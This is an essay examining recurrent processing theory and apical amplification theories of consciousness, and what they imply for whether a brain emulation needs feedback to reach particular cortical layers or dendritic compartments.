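Lamme describes recurrence mainly by its effects. When higher and lower areas interact, areas that handle different attributes of a scene can exchange information. This supports perceptual grouping, the assignment of separate features to one object. The philosopher Benjamin Kozuch defends Lamme's theory, which he calls local recurrency theory. He explains in *A new low* that a V1 cell at first responds only to what lies in its receptive field, such as a patch of texture. Once signals arrive from higher areas and neighbouring cells, its response also reflects whether the texture belongs to an object or to the background.

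Suppose seven V1 cells respond to a row of seven short lines, one line per cell. The middle three lines lean left and the others lean right. Each cell receives a line of the orientation it prefers, so feedforward input makes all seven fire at 10 spikes per second, and their firing rates do not distinguish the middle three. Cells in V2, which have larger receptive fields, detect the two places where the orientation changes and send feedback to the three cells between them. Let each V1 cell's new response be r(1 + b), where r is its feedforward response and b is the feedback it receives. If b is 0.3 for the middle cells and 0 for the rest, the firing rates become 10, 10, 13, 13, 13, 10, 10, which separates the middle three lines, the figure, from the background. Feedback that raised all seven cells to 13 would produce more activity but would not separate the two.

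The formula does not specify whether b arrives in layer 1 or layer 5, on a tuft or on a basal dendrite. Any arrangement that gives each cell the same b at the same time produces the same row. But the formula determines more than one result. Adding 3 spikes per second to the middle cells would also give 13, yet it would make a cell fire even where there was no line. So anyone who says that only the effect of feedback matters has to mean its effect across the whole range of images, which is a stricter condition than matching one result.

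Responding to the right features is not enough either. Lamme's *The Crack of Dawn* collects evidence that the brain detects features and sorts objects into categories without consciousness. Most visual neurons are as selective under anaesthesia as in a waking animal. A digit 7, masked so that nobody sees it, can speed up or slow down a person's judgement of whether the next number is above or below 5. Faces and houses also activate the regions specialised for them when experimenters make them invisible by showing the two eyes versions in opposite colours. An emulation with well-tuned edge detectors and face cells would therefore have reproduced only what Lamme thinks a brain can do without consciousness.

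Lamme describes what is missing using a comparison from the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi. A photodiode can distinguish a black screen from a white one. A person who sees a black screen also distinguishes it from a red screen, a black table, a dog and countless other things. A face cell resembles the photodiode because it signals a face whatever the colour, size or expression. Consciously seeing a friend's sad, brown face involves all these properties at once, as belonging to one thing. On the permissive view, feedback matters because it helps to combine them. Lamme also finds that surprisingly many visual functions run unconsciously, so it is risky to treat any single function as the mark of conscious sight.

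### Whether layers are a condition

In a 2006 paper, Lamme proposes defining consciousness as recurrent processing and sets no condition on layers or dendrites. His definition covers horizontal connections as well as feedback, and these pathways need not end in the same layers, so it can hardly require a single target layer. Lamme also cites Tononi's view that recurrent interactions between cortical neurons are crucial, and that the regions sustaining them determine only the kind of experience.

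Lamme's method for finding the boundary of consciousness also supports this view. *The Crack of Dawn* compares the task to classifying dolphins. Zoologists start with animals that everyone agrees are fish or mammals, find the differences that explain the other differences, such as breathing and reproduction, and then disregard the dolphin's swimming. For vision, the clear cases are a waking person who describes a face and a person looking at a face hidden by proper visual masking. The same synapses lie in the same layers in both cases, but the activity differs. A defender of the permissive answer can conclude that laminar wiring, like swimming, does not separate the two classes.

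This argument is weaker than it looks, because the wiring stays constant from trial to trial, so comparing seen and masked faces cannot show whether the wiring is necessary. The same comparison would also fail to show that neurons need oxygen. Kozuch allows that local recurrence produces consciousness only under certain background conditions, probably including brainstem activity, and laminar wiring could be another. Lamme's silence is not a denial either, because the theory is unfinished. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) give it as an example of a theory whose supporters have not yet worked out necessary and sufficient conditions.

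Lamme's position is also difficult to use in support of the view that only function matters, because he wants to define consciousness in neural terms and hopes that the molecules that sustain recurrence will help explain it. Someone could accept his definition, regard the choice of layer as irrelevant, and still insist that consciousness requires living neurons.

Brain damage provides some evidence that the exact route of a loop can change. A magnetic pulse over V5, the human counterpart of MT, makes people with healthy brains see a moving flash of light. Alvaro Pascual-Leone and Vincent Walsh found in 2001 that suppressing V1 about 25 milliseconds later abolished the flash, as expected if seeing motion requires a loop between the two areas. But GY, a patient blind in half of his visual field after damage to V1 on one side, saw such a flash in the blind half when experimenters stimulated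 V5 on both sides of his brain. He did not see one there when they stimulated V5 only on the damaged side.

Kozuch concludes that V1 is usually necessary, but that other sources of activity can occasionally help to establish recurrence without it. If so, a person can still see motion after a large change in the pathway. This is about the best human evidence that any effective feedback is enough, but it falls well short of proof. Kozuch infers the recurrence partly from the fact that GY saw something, and GY's remaining visual areas still had their ordinary layers.

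### From a loop to an organised scene

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues turned several theories of consciousness into a checklist for AI in *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), and developed the approach in a 2025 journal paper. Each item on the checklist, which they call an indicator, is a property that would make a system a better candidate for consciousness if the theory behind it were right. Two indicators come from RPT. The first is algorithmic recurrence, in which a system repeatedly applies the same operation to its own results. The second is perceptual processing that produces organised, integrated representations.

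Algorithmic recurrence does not require wires that form a circle. In an emulation, the program can calculate V1's state at step 11 from the input and V2's state at step 10, then use the result to update V2. The same processor may handle both areas in turn. Some researchers, including Doerig, Schurger and Herzog (2018) in *The Unfolding Argument*, object that this property cannot explain consciousness at all. A more immediate problem for supporters of RPT is that the condition, taken literally, is very easy to meet. A program that starts with 8 and keeps halving it meets the condition, because it applies one operation to its own results.

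The halving program does not satisfy the second indicator, and neither do many more elaborate loops. Suppose a scene contains a red square and a green circle. A system that records only "red, green, square, circle" would give the same description of a green square and a red circle. Feedback might keep all four detectors active for longer without removing the ambiguity. An integrated representation has to join red to the square and green to the circle. An organised one also has to represent how the objects are arranged, for example that the square is in front of the circle and hides part of it.

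A system could satisfy both indicators and still lack what Lamme describes. It might organise the scene in one forward pass while an unrelated loop adjusted the brightness. Under RPT, recurrence should do at least some of the organising. An engineer could test this by cutting the loop and checking whether the system still binds red to the square.

Neither indicator mentions layers, which is unsurprising given the assumption behind them. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) point out that both papers by Butlin's group assume computational functionalism, roughly the thesis that the right computation is enough for consciousness. On that assumption, wiring can matter only through its effect on the computation. Chandaria and colleagues argue that theories disagree about the level of description on which consciousness depends, and they place a system's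 intrinsic causal structure one level below its computation. Moving a synapse from layer 1 to layer 5 might change the causal structure without changing the computation. The view that any effective feedback is enough therefore relies on the indicators' underlying assumption that the computational level is the one that matters.

### Two weightings of biological similarity

The Digital Consciousness Model assigns weights to biological detail. The research group Rethink Priorities and its collaborators built it to assess the evidence for consciousness in AI systems and animals. According to Shiller and colleagues, the first version contains 13 "stances" (views about what indicates consciousness), 20 general features that may be relevant under these stances, and 206 concrete indicators. For most indicators, experts estimate how likely a system is to have them. For each stance, the model then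 uses Bayes' rule to update the probability that the system is conscious.

Two of the stances represent RPT. The "pure" version drops biological realism. In the "perceptual" version, biological similarity counts moderately in a system's favour, and its absence counts only slightly against the system.

Some invented numbers illustrate the asymmetry. Suppose a system has a 50 per cent chance of being conscious, and that 20 per cent of conscious systems have some feature, compared with 5 per cent of unconscious ones. Finding the feature raises the probability of consciousness to 80 per cent, but failing to find it lowers the probability only to about 46 per cent. The absence of a highly demanding feature is stronger evidence. If 99 per cent of conscious systems had the feature, compared with half of unconscious ones, its absence would lower the probability from 50 per cent to about 2 per cent.

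Leaving out the layers would not weaken the case that an emulation is conscious under the pure stance, as long as the emulation kept its recurrence, but it might weaken the case slightly under the perceptual stance. Shiller and colleagues define biological similarity as resemblance to systems associated with consciousness, particularly in how they process information. They focus on "general biological patterns rather than specific implementations". An emulation without layers could still share many of these patterns with a brain, although it would fail the related indicator of being carbon-based. Even a complete failure on biological similarity would be only weak evidence against its being conscious.

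These weights express an interpretation of RPT, not measurements of what brains need. The feature is also too broad to distinguish a missing layer from a misplaced synapse on an apical tuft. The output of such models depends heavily on their assumptions. For example, Chandaria and colleagues used a different Bayesian model for illustrative assessments of current language models, and obtained probabilities from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on how they interpreted the evidence and which levels of description they favoured.

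### Loops in very small systems

If recurrence were sufficient for consciousness, two neurons that excite each other would be conscious. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007), in *Consciousness & the small network argument*, raise this objection to recurrent processing theory (RPT) and several other theories. The spinal cord contains a real example of a small recurrent circuit. The motor neurons that carry out reflexes excite small inhibitory neurons called Renshaw cells, which in turn inhibit the motor neurons. Few people would say this loop has experiences of its own.

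Herzog and colleagues imagine a line of 10^10 neurons, each connected only to its immediate neighbours, and see no reason to think it more capable of consciousness than a line of three. A small network can include attention as one extra input. They also describe a network of nine neurons, in three weakly connected groups, that would satisfy a measure of complexity proposed by Tononi and Gerald Edelman. They conclude that recurrence may well be part of a sufficient condition for consciousness but cannot be sufficient alone.

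One reply is to accept that small networks have a trace of consciousness. Herzog and colleagues cite Lamme's 2006 paper as an example of this position, though Lamme does not discuss two-neuron networks there and refers to recurrent interactions "of sufficient strength". On this view, if two groups of three neurons each have an experience, it is unclear whether connecting them would produce one experience, leave two, or create several new ones. V1 alone contains an enormous number of loops, so a defender of the view would also have to explain why a person does not have an enormous number of separate visual experiences.

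The functional reading of RPT is a better reply, since a Renshaw cell does not help to organise a visual scene. But it only makes the smallest qualifying system somewhat larger. In *Challenges for theories of consciousness*, Lamme (2018) concedes that a few mechanisms, or a few lines of code, can model integration and feature binding, and that versions of these functions exist throughout the animal kingdom and perhaps in plants. The row of seven cells described earlier separates a figure from its background, and a spreadsheet could run it. Lamme thinks rival theories face the same difficulty, because a third neuron is enough to distinguish local from global recurrence.

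### Candidates for the missing ingredient

Lamme thinks we must either accept that consciousness is far more widespread than most people believe or find a missing ingredient that sets a lower limit on which beings or devices can have it. He suggests looking for that ingredient in neurobiology. If it depended on cortical layers, the view that any effective feedback is enough would be wrong.

Lamme's most specific biological candidate is the NMDA receptor, which he named in 2006 as part of the machinery that sustains recurrence. The receptor responds to the chemical messenger glutamate, but magnesium blocks its channel until the surrounding membrane is partly excited. Feedback through these receptors would therefore act mainly on cells that were already responding. Researchers have proposed that NMDA receptors at long-distance feedback connections play a critical role in conscious perception,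 and Klatzmann (2025) describes the experimental support as partial.

An emulator can give even a point neuron an NMDA-like input whose effect grows with the cell's voltage, so including NMDA receptors does not by itself require modelling layers. But a real receptor responds to the voltage in its own stretch of dendrite. If that matters, the emulation needs cells with compartments, which brings this view closer to the theory of apical amplification. Even then, the emulation does not need to record the layer. NMDA receptors also would not set the lower limit that Lamme wants because, as Herzog and colleagues observe, even two neurons can have them.

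Synaptic plasticity, which Lamme ties to recurrence, is another candidate. Its simplest rule is Δw = η × pre × post, where w is the strength of a synapse, η is a learning rate, and pre and post are the activities of the cells on either side. The rule does not include cortical depth. An emulation that moved synapses to a different depth but let them learn might therefore keep something Lamme considers central, while one that copied every feedback pathway but froze all its synapses would not. Lamme's argument does not settle whether a system has to be able to change in order to be conscious at a given moment.

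Lamme has also suggested that the change from unconscious to conscious processing may depend on how far recurrent interactions extend in space or time. A minimum extent or duration would exclude the smallest or briefest loops, but any particular threshold would seem arbitrary without an explanation of why experience begins there. Neither criterion requires feedback to target particular cortical layers.

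Adding a requirement for laminar wiring would not make feedback sufficient for consciousness. Two pyramidal cells whose axons ended on each other's tufts in layer 1 would form a loop with textbook feedback anatomy, but they would be no more plausible as a conscious system than any other two cells. The requirement would exclude plants, spreadsheets and the spinal cord, but it would not explain why small pieces of cortex are not conscious. A theory based on cortical loops needs a lower limit there most.

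### Kozuch's revision

Kozuch first states the theory as the claim that a visual content is conscious if and only if loops between V1 and a higher area represent it. He then narrows it to simple contents such as brightness, hue, shape and motion, and replaces V1 and the higher area with "early" and "mid-level" visual areas. He also requires the loops to represent the content "in the right way", because only some types of recurrence may be sufficient, or the recurrence may have to last long enough.

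The change from V1 to early areas reflects mixed evidence about V2. Magnetic pulses over V2 between 44 and 104 milliseconds after an image appears can prevent people from seeing it, and damage to V2 can leave a blind patch in the visual field. But monkeys with lesions confined to V2 still perceived simple properties, such as brightness, though they stopped perceiving complex ones, such as shape independent of viewpoint. Kozuch thinks the safest assumption is that V2 is necessary only for perceiving the more complex properties.

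This revision excludes Renshaw cells and isolated pairs of neurons because they are not visual areas. But in an emulation, a block of computer memory is not anatomically a visual area either. If simulated V2 qualifies, it must be because of its role in processing images. A small artificial system could have a comparable role, so the lower limit is uncertain again.

It is also unclear how strong the feedback must be. In one brain-imaging experiment, masked words that people did not see produced 19 per cent as much activity as visible words in visual areas beyond V1, and 9 per cent as much in the fusiform cortex, a region that responds selectively to words and faces. Kozuch takes the drop as a sign that the masked words never entered recurrent loops, but the loops might have been present and weak. In that case, feedback can be specific but too weak to make anything conscious, and an emulator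 would have to reproduce its strength as well as its content.

The phrase "in the right way" allows for a condition on dendrites. If researchers found that only feedback to apical tufts produced the right type of recurrence, Kozuch's formula could include that condition without being reworded. But his examples concern the type and duration of recurrence, and neither requires a particular laminar arrangement.

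### What V2 would have to do to V1

On the permissive view, V2's activity must affect V1 while V1 is still processing the same image, and V1's altered activity must then influence V2 or other higher areas to complete the loop. The timing is relative to the rest of the simulated brain. An emulation running at a tenth of normal speed would stretch 100 milliseconds into a second without changing the order of events. In monkeys, the direct connections that Siu's group traced from V2 to the V1 cells that project to it are one route for this loop, but on this view another route would also be enough.

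The feedback must also carry information about the scene. A uniform boost to all of V1 would not be enough, nor would a signal that varied from cell to cell but was unrelated to the image. The emulation's builders could test this by replacing V2's feedback with feedback recorded while the emulation viewed a different image. If V1 still separated the figure from its background just as well, V2's feedback was not contributing to the separation.

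Kozuch counts both V1 and V2 as early areas and requires the loop to include a mid-level area such as V4 or V5, so a loop between V1 and V2 alone would not be enough. On this view, feedback from V2 to V1 might matter as one link in a longer loop. The monkey lesions suggest that the loop could bypass V2 for a simple property such as brightness.

These conditions cover what it would take to have some organised visual experience, but an emulation of a particular person has to do more. Feedback trained from scratch might group a scene sensibly but differently from the original brain, so that the emulation saw a vase in an ambiguous drawing where the person saw two faces. To avoid this, the emulation has to reproduce the effect of V2's feedback on each V1 cell, or on groups of cells if that is detailed enough, for all the images the person might meet. An engineer might move V2's synapses to other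 branches, refit their strengths, and compare V1's responses before and after. If the responses matched across a large and varied set of images, including ones not used for the fitting, someone who holds this view would have no reason to think the move had changed what the emulation saw.

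## The view that feedback must amplify through apical dendrites

On the permissive view, V2's feedback may enter a V1 cell anywhere, as long as it has the right effect on the cell's firing. Some researchers who study consciousness at the level of single cells think the point of entry matters. They hold that feedback helps make a percept conscious by reaching the apical tuft, away from the sensory input, and strengthening the cell's response to that input. Marvan, Polák and colleagues (2021) set out this view in *Apical amplification*.

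### From one spike to a burst

The theory applies mainly to the large pyramidal cells in the deeper part of layer 5. Each cell sums input from its basal dendrites at the cell body and input from its tuft in a second zone near the top of the apical trunk. *Apical Function in Neocortical Pyramidal Cells* (Phillips, Bachmann and Storm, 2018) explains that the trunk is full of channels that open at certain voltages and can regenerate a signal. Without these channels, signals from the tuft would mostly fade on the way down.

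When a line appears that a V1 cell is tuned to, input to the basal dendrites brings the cell body to its threshold, and the cell fires an ordinary spike, carried by sodium. The spike travels out along the axon and also back up the trunk to the apical zone, where it briefly lowers the threshold for a different kind of spike, carried by calcium. If feedback excites the tuft at about the same time, the apical zone fires a calcium spike. This lasts more than 10 milliseconds, far longer than a sodium spike, and spreads down the trunk to the cell body. The cell then fires a burst of two to four spikes within about 20 milliseconds, instead of the single spike that the line alone would have produced.

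Matthew Larkum and colleagues worked out this sequence in slices of brain tissue, with electrodes at several points on the same cell. Current at the apical zone alone had little or no effect on the cell body, and current at the cell body alone produced one spike. Both together produced a burst of three. According to *Modeling the calcium spike as a threshold triggered fixed waveform*, the two inputs had to arrive within 20 to 30 milliseconds of each other, and at the best timing a calcium spike needed only half the usual apical current. Silverstein, Zolnik and colleagues (2026), in *Apical integration theory provides a neural basis for understanding disorganization and consciousness*, report a gain of up to fourfold, from about 2.5 spikes per second to about 10. Three-spike bursts stand out because they are rare in spontaneous activity. *Physiology of Layer 5 Pyramidal Neurons in Mouse Primary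 Visual Cortex* also links bursts to coincidence detection, in the area where much of the research on feedback is done.

However, a burst can occur without feedback. If the cell body fires fast enough, its spikes can set off a calcium spike without input from the tuft. Physiologists have also seen calcium spikes that were not started by a returning spike. In slices, the calcium spike does not always reach the cell body, because a stretch of trunk some 200 to 400 micrometres above it can block the tuft's influence. A model cell that burst only when basal and apical input coincided would capture the main idea but miss these cases.

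### How inhibitory cells open and close the tuft

Inhibitory cells control the tuft, so excitation in layer 1 does not automatically lead to bursts. SOM cells, identified by the peptide somatostatin, steadily inhibit the apical dendrites. VIP cells, identified by another peptide, mainly inhibit SOM cells. When VIP cells near a pyramidal cell become active, the SOM cells quieten and the tuft can respond to its input. Marvan and colleagues describe a blanket of inhibition from which VIP cells release a selected few pyramidal cells at a time. Parvalbumin cells act mostly near the cell body, so inhibition, like excitation, largely differs between the cell body and the tuft.

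This could be how fibres from the cingulate cortex strengthen responses in mouse V1 through inhibitory cells alone. The fibres may let the tufts respond to excitation from other sources.

Apical amplification also depends on the general state of the brain. The apical dendrites contain many channels that let current leak through the membrane, which weakens signals from the tuft. Noradrenaline, one of the chemicals that keep an animal alert, reduces the leak. Noradrenaline is low in slow-wave sleep, and apical input then has almost no effect on the cell's output. Phillips, Bachmann and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular psychology*, call this mode apical isolation. Some experiments, examined in a later section, suggest that anaesthetics also disconnect the tuft.

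On this account, the targets of the inhibitory cells matter as much as V2's synapses, so an emulation would have to copy both. Inhibition at the tuft removes only the amplification, while inhibition at the cell body can silence the cell.

### Apical amplification and dendritic integration theory

Marvan and colleagues start from the finding that the same sensory areas respond to seen and unseen stimuli, but usually more weakly to unseen ones, even when the stimulus itself is the same. In binocular rivalry, for example, each eye gets a different picture, and a person sees first one and then the other although neither picture changes. Marvan and colleagues infer that unconscious content must be amplified in some way to become conscious. They propose that apical input provides this amplification once the input passes a minimum level. In their view, basal input fixes the content, such as a line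 leaning left, and apical input determines whether that content becomes conscious.

This inference is not very secure. The weaker response could result from not seeing the stimulus, and brain scans cannot easily distinguish a stronger response in the same cells from a longer or more synchronised one. Amplification is also not enough by itself, as Phillips, Bachmann and Storm accept. In a rat model of absence epilepsy, whose seizures interrupt consciousness, the cell body and the apical dendrite become too tightly coupled. Phillips and colleagues suggest that many cells then amplify at once, and conclude that consciousness depends on amplifying only some signals.

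The theory explains masking neatly. Sensory signals take roughly 80 milliseconds to reach the cortex, while the contextual signals that an image sets off take 100 to 250. If a mask follows an image by about 70 milliseconds, the contextual signals from the image reach the tufts just as the mask's own signals reach the basal dendrites. The cells then amplify the mask's signals, so the person sees the mask and misses the image. On this theory the feedback arrives too late to amplify the image, whereas on Lamme's account the mask interferes with the feedback that the image needs.

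Dendritic integration theory is closely related. Jaan Aru, Mototaka Suzuki and Larkum proposed it in 2020. Bachmann, Suzuki and Aru (2020) also proposed it in *Dendritic integration theory*, describing it as a theory of both the state and the contents of consciousness. It gives the thalamus a larger role. Layer 5 cells take part in loops with the higher-order thalamus, the parts of the thalamus that mostly relay signals between cortical areas, and in loops between cortical areas. Aru, Suzuki and colleagues (2019) had already argued in *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness* that these two kinds of loop meet in layer 5 cells, which would explain why what a person experiences depends on how awake they are.

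*Laminar specificity of the auditory perceptual awareness negativity*, a modelling study, points out that the two theories have much in common. Both require model cells with several compartments and rely on calcium spikes in the tuft, and in both, bursts amplify the ascending sensory signal. They differ mainly in emphasis. Dendritic integration theory concentrates on states of consciousness, while Marvan and colleagues place more weight on noradrenaline and on the wide variety of inputs that reach the tuft.

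The one substantive dispute is whether the two zones must match in content. Marvan and colleagues take dendritic integration theory to require that the tuft and the cell body receive signals about the same thing, and they reject this requirement for three reasons. First, the tuft's inputs are too varied. Some come from the amygdala and concern emotional significance, so they have no orientation to match with that of a line. Second, all these inputs add up to a single voltage, which cannot specify any content. Third, V1 cells would have to take on the large receptive fields of the V2 cells that send them feedback, and they don't. Marvan and colleagues require only that both zones receive net excitation at the same time.

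The argument about the single voltage is sound, but it does not rule out matching. A V2 cell that detects a contour might excite the tufts of only those V1 cells whose lines lie along it. The match would then be in the wiring, and the voltage would only reflect that it had occurred. Silverstein and colleagues still describe amplification as what happens when feedback matches the sensory input. The disagreement matters for emulation. If V2's feedback went to the wrong V1 cells, and all of them happened to be responding to something, they would still amplify. That is all Marvan and colleagues require for each cell, but on a matching theory the feedback would not have served its purpose.

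### Recurrence as a trigger

Marvan and colleagues present apical amplification as a mechanism for RPT, not a rival to it. They note that recurrent signals act heavily on apical dendrites, both directly and through inhibitory cells. But they change the theory by arguing that amplification inside cells, "not recurrence per se", helps make a percept conscious. Recurrence contributes by triggering this amplification, which strengthens the effect of the amplified cells' output on other areas.

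Lamme treats the exchange between areas as the important event, while Marvan and colleagues treat it as one way among others of getting excitation to the tuft. For instance, sounds can make a faint flash easier to detect, and primary auditory and visual cortex are connected through layer 1. Marvan and colleagues count this as the same kind of amplification, although it does not require V1 to send a signal up to V2 and get one back.

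Separate zones also solve a problem that RPT leaves open. If V1 cells mixed V2's signals with their own input, their output would no longer reliably indicate what was in their small patch of the scene. With separate zones, V2's feedback can strengthen a V1 cell's response while leaving it a response to that patch.

### An additive and an amplifying cell

Two invented model cells show the difference. Each has a basal input *b*, an apical input *a* and a threshold of 10. The additive cell, a point neuron, outputs max(0, *b* + *a* − 10). The amplifying cell outputs max(0, *b* − 10) × (1 + 0.5*a*).

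| Basal input *b* | Apical input *a* | Additive cell | Amplifying cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 12 | 5 | 7 | 7 |
| 6 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 15 | 5 | 0 |

With a clear line in view (*b* = 12), the two cells give the same output as each other, with or without this amount of feedback. An engineer who tested them only on such images would think they were interchangeable. With a faint line (*b* = 6), feedback pushes the additive cell over its threshold, while the amplifying cell stays silent. With no line at all but strong feedback, the additive cell fires at 5. Later areas would receive the same signal from it for a strong line without feedback (*b* = 15, *a* = 0). If the feedback from V2 reflected an expectation of a line, V1's output would seem to confirm that expectation even though no line was there. In this sense, additive feedback risks something like hallucination.

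The drawback of this protection is that context cannot help the amplifying cell respond to a line too faint to make it fire. But real cells are noisy, so a faint line will sometimes produce a spike by chance, which feedback can then turn into a burst.

The example also shows why the site of inhibition matters. If SOM cells cancel the apical input to the amplifying cell in the second row, its output drops from 7 to 2. If the same inhibition takes 5 away from the basal input instead, the output drops to 0.

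The formula uses multiplication only for convenience. The argument requires only the weaker assumption that apical input does nothing when basal input is below threshold. Silverstein and colleagues describe the effect of apical input as multiplicative, but Phillips, Bachmann and Storm say that contextual modulation is very different from multiplying, and doubt that these bursts implement multiplication.

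### Loops that run away

In *Constraints on cortical and thalamic projections*, published before most of the work on dendrites, Crick and Koch (1998) raised another risk of feedback that can drive a cell. They proposed that the connections between visual areas never form strong, directed loops. If V1 and V2 could strongly drive each other, each round of activity would feed the next, and they suggested that the cortex would go into uncontrolled oscillations. Marvan and colleagues adopt this argument and hold that a loop is safe if, in at least one of its stages, the connections can only amplify a response to input from outside the loop.

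The two model cells can test this. Suppose V2 doubles whatever a V1 cell sends it and returns the result as apical input, while a line keeps *b* at 12. Both cells then output 2, 6, 14 and 30 on successive steps. When the line disappears and *b* falls to 0, the amplifying cell's output drops to 0 at the next step, while the additive cell's output keeps growing to 50, 90 and 170.

Amplification therefore stops a loop from sustaining itself, but activity can still grow while the line is present. Marvan and colleagues recognise that apical dendrites are part of positive feedback loops and could amplify too much. In their account, inhibitory cells prevent this.

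Driving feedback can also be stable if it is weak. If V2 returned half of V1's output instead of double, the additive cell would go through 2, 3 and 3.5 and settle near 4, then fall silent when the line disappeared. Crick and Koch's argument therefore counts only against strong driving loops. The small receptive fields of V1 cells are also evidence against driving feedback. If feedback from V2 could make V1 cells fire by itself, they should respond to stimuli anywhere in the larger receptive fields of V2 cells, and Phillips, Bachmann and Storm note that physiologists rarely observe this. But additive feedback too weak to make V1 cells fire by itself would also leave their receptive fields small. Neither argument shows that feedback has to arrive in a separate compartment.

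### Amplification in terms of information

Almost any excitatory input makes a cell's response stronger, so the theory needs a stricter definition of amplification. Marvan and colleagues use one from Kay and Phillips (2020), in which one set of inputs amplifies a second if it changes how much information the output carries about the second set, while the output carries no information specifically about the first.

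The definition is so demanding that neither model cell meets it, though the amplifying cell comes closer. Suppose *b* is either 6 or 12 and *a* is either 0 or 5, with all four combinations equally likely. The additive cell gives a different output for each combination (0, 1, 2 or 7), so its output identifies both inputs and carries one bit about the line and one bit about the context. The amplifying cell gives 0 whenever *b* is 6, and otherwise 2 or 7. Its output also carries one bit about the line, but only half a bit about the context, because the context affects the output only when the line is strong enough.

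A pair of cells can do better. Suppose one responds most to lines that lean left and the other to lines that lean right, and later areas respond to whichever fires more. On noisy images, the cell that matches the line might fire more 60 per cent of the time without apical input and 90 per cent of the time with it. If both orientations are equally common, knowing which cell fires more gives about 0.03 bits of information on the line's orientation in the first case and 0.53 in the second. Each cell fires more half the time in both cases, so knowing which one does gives no information about whether there was any apical input.

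Phillips and colleagues use a slightly looser version, in which the amplifying input may convey a little information about itself. They report that current injections into the dendrites of rodent layer 5 cells, and detailed models of such cells, confirm that apical input can work this way. Neither version of the definition mentions dendrites, bursts or calcium spikes, so any system with the right relation between its inputs and its output would satisfy it.

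### Dreams and apical drive

A sleeping person can have vivid visual experiences with closed eyes. This is hard to explain if consciousness requires apical input to amplify a response to the senses. Visual imagery and hallucinations raise the same problem. Marvan and colleagues reply that in these cases apical input alone makes the cells fire, which they call apical drive.

There is some support for apical drive, in which apical input contributes directly to a cell's firing. Phillips, Bachmann and Storm cite a 2009 experiment in which Susan Atkinson and Stephen Williams saw this happen after blocking leak channels in tissue slices. Phillips and colleagues also suspect that high arousal can let contextual input drive firing, which might be why mice trained to detect a touch sometimes respond when there is none. Silverstein and colleagues similarly suggest that extreme levels of noradrenaline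 could let contextual signals through as if they were sensory ones, and they connect apical drive with acute psychosis.

Sleep is hard to reconcile with this view. Most vivid dreams occur in REM sleep, when noradrenaline is very low and acetylcholine, another chemical involved in arousal, is high. Phillips and colleagues think this combination produces a form of apical drive. Marvan and colleagues are inconsistent on this point. They assume that apical input drives cells during dreams, but elsewhere in the same paper they write that it has little or no effect in REM sleep. They attribute this to low levels of noradrenaline and acetylcholine, although their own diagram shows acetylcholine at its highest during dreaming.

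Drive is also difficult to distinguish from amplification in a living person. Muckli's group could identify a scene from fMRI activity in a patch of V1 that received no information about it from the eyes. This does not establish apical drive in awake people because, as Marvan and colleagues point out, fMRI mostly reflects activity at synapses. The cells in the patch may have received contextual input without firing in response to it.

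If apical drive is real, the theory must be limited or revised. Marvan and colleagues limit their claim to perception, so another account would have to explain dreams. A defender could instead say that the tuft's effect on the cell's output matters, whether the tuft amplifies that output or drives it. That would cover dreams, but it would abandon the idea that feedback must never become part of the message. It would also bring back the problem of strong loops, since feedback that drives cells in a dream could sustain itself. Something other than the amplifying arrangement would then have to restrain it.

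An emulation would need to change modes as well. If its V1 contained only the amplifying cells from the example, V1 would stay silent in the dark whatever the rest of the emulation imagined. If it contained only additive cells, strong expectations could make them fire while the emulation was awake. A closer copy would let the leak in the apical dendrite change with the simulated levels of noradrenaline and acetylcholine.

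### The unfolding argument

In their unfolding argument, Doerig and colleagues claim that for any network with loops, some network without loops produces the same outputs from the same inputs. Experiments on consciousness rely on outputs such as verbal reports, so they could never show that only the network with loops is conscious. Doerig and colleagues conclude that a theory that ties consciousness to the loops is either false or untestable.

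Marvan and colleagues claim in a footnote that their view escapes this argument, because they do not treat recurrence itself as the source of consciousness. For example, instead of running the V1 cell in the doubling loop for four steps, an engineer could build four copies of it in a row. Each copy gets basal input of 12 and passes its output to its own copy of V2, which doubles the output and sends it to the tuft of the next V1 cell. The four V1 cells give 2, 6, 14 and 30, as before, but no signal returns to a cell it came from. Each V1 copy still has two compartments and amplifies. If consciousness depends on amplification, the original and unfolded networks have the same status under the theory, and the argument does not apply.

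An engineer could also replace each two-compartment cell with a group of point neurons without loops, which can approximate the amplifying cell's output as closely as anyone likes over any limited range of inputs. The reports would stay the same even though the apical compartments were gone, so experiments that rely on reports could not show that this change removed consciousness either. The amplifying mechanism also contains a small loop, in which a spike travels up the trunk and a calcium spike comes back down, and the engineer could unfold that too.

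Marvan and colleagues could answer that the group of point neurons also amplifies, since it meets Kay and Phillips's definition whenever the original cell does. The argument would then not threaten their view, but the view would no longer require apical dendrites and would become a version of the permissive view with a stricter condition on what feedback must do. They could instead insist on the dendrites and deny that only outputs count as evidence, since physiologists can record from dendrites directly. But Lamme can say the same about recordings of feedback, so this reply gives their view no advantage over RPT. The footnote is right about loops between cells, but the argument still applies to a theory that requires real compartments.

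The claim also seems to allow consciousness without loops. An experimenter could record every signal that reaches the tufts of an emulated V1 while the emulation looks at a garden, then cut the connections that carry those signals, show the same garden again, and play the recording into the tufts at the right moments. If everything else is the same, each V1 cell bursts exactly as it did before, but the loop is open because V1 can no longer affect the feedback it receives. The permissive view implies that an essential condition for consciousness is gone, but if recurrence matters only as a trigger, it is hard to say what is missing.

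Marvan and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, and they could resist it. They claim only that amplification is necessary for the network activity behind human perception, and they deny that experience occurs in single cells. But then they need to say what the network has to do, and if that includes a loop, the unfolding argument applies to their view after all. Dendritic integration theory is clearer on this point. As Silverstein and colleagues describe it, normal conscious perception requires closed loops between cortex and thalamus, so replacing the thalamus's input with a recording would break the required circuit. Its proponents therefore have a reason to reject the replayed garden, but the theory remains open to the unfolding argument.

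### Compartments without layers

As a claim about real cells, the view requires feedback and sensory input to arrive in separate compartments. Schuman, Dellal and colleagues (2021) explain in *Neocortical Layer 1* that a feedback signal sharing a compartment with many sensory inputs would have difficulty making much difference to the cell's output.

Two compartments may not be enough for every purpose. Phillips and colleagues prefer two, partly because other cells have to interpret the output. By their count, two sets of inputs give 6 components of information to distinguish, three give 20, and four give 168. But Silverstein and colleagues treat the stretch of trunk that controls the tuft's influence as a third zone with its own inputs, including some from the thalamus. An emulator could start with two compartments and check whether adding the third changes when cells burst.

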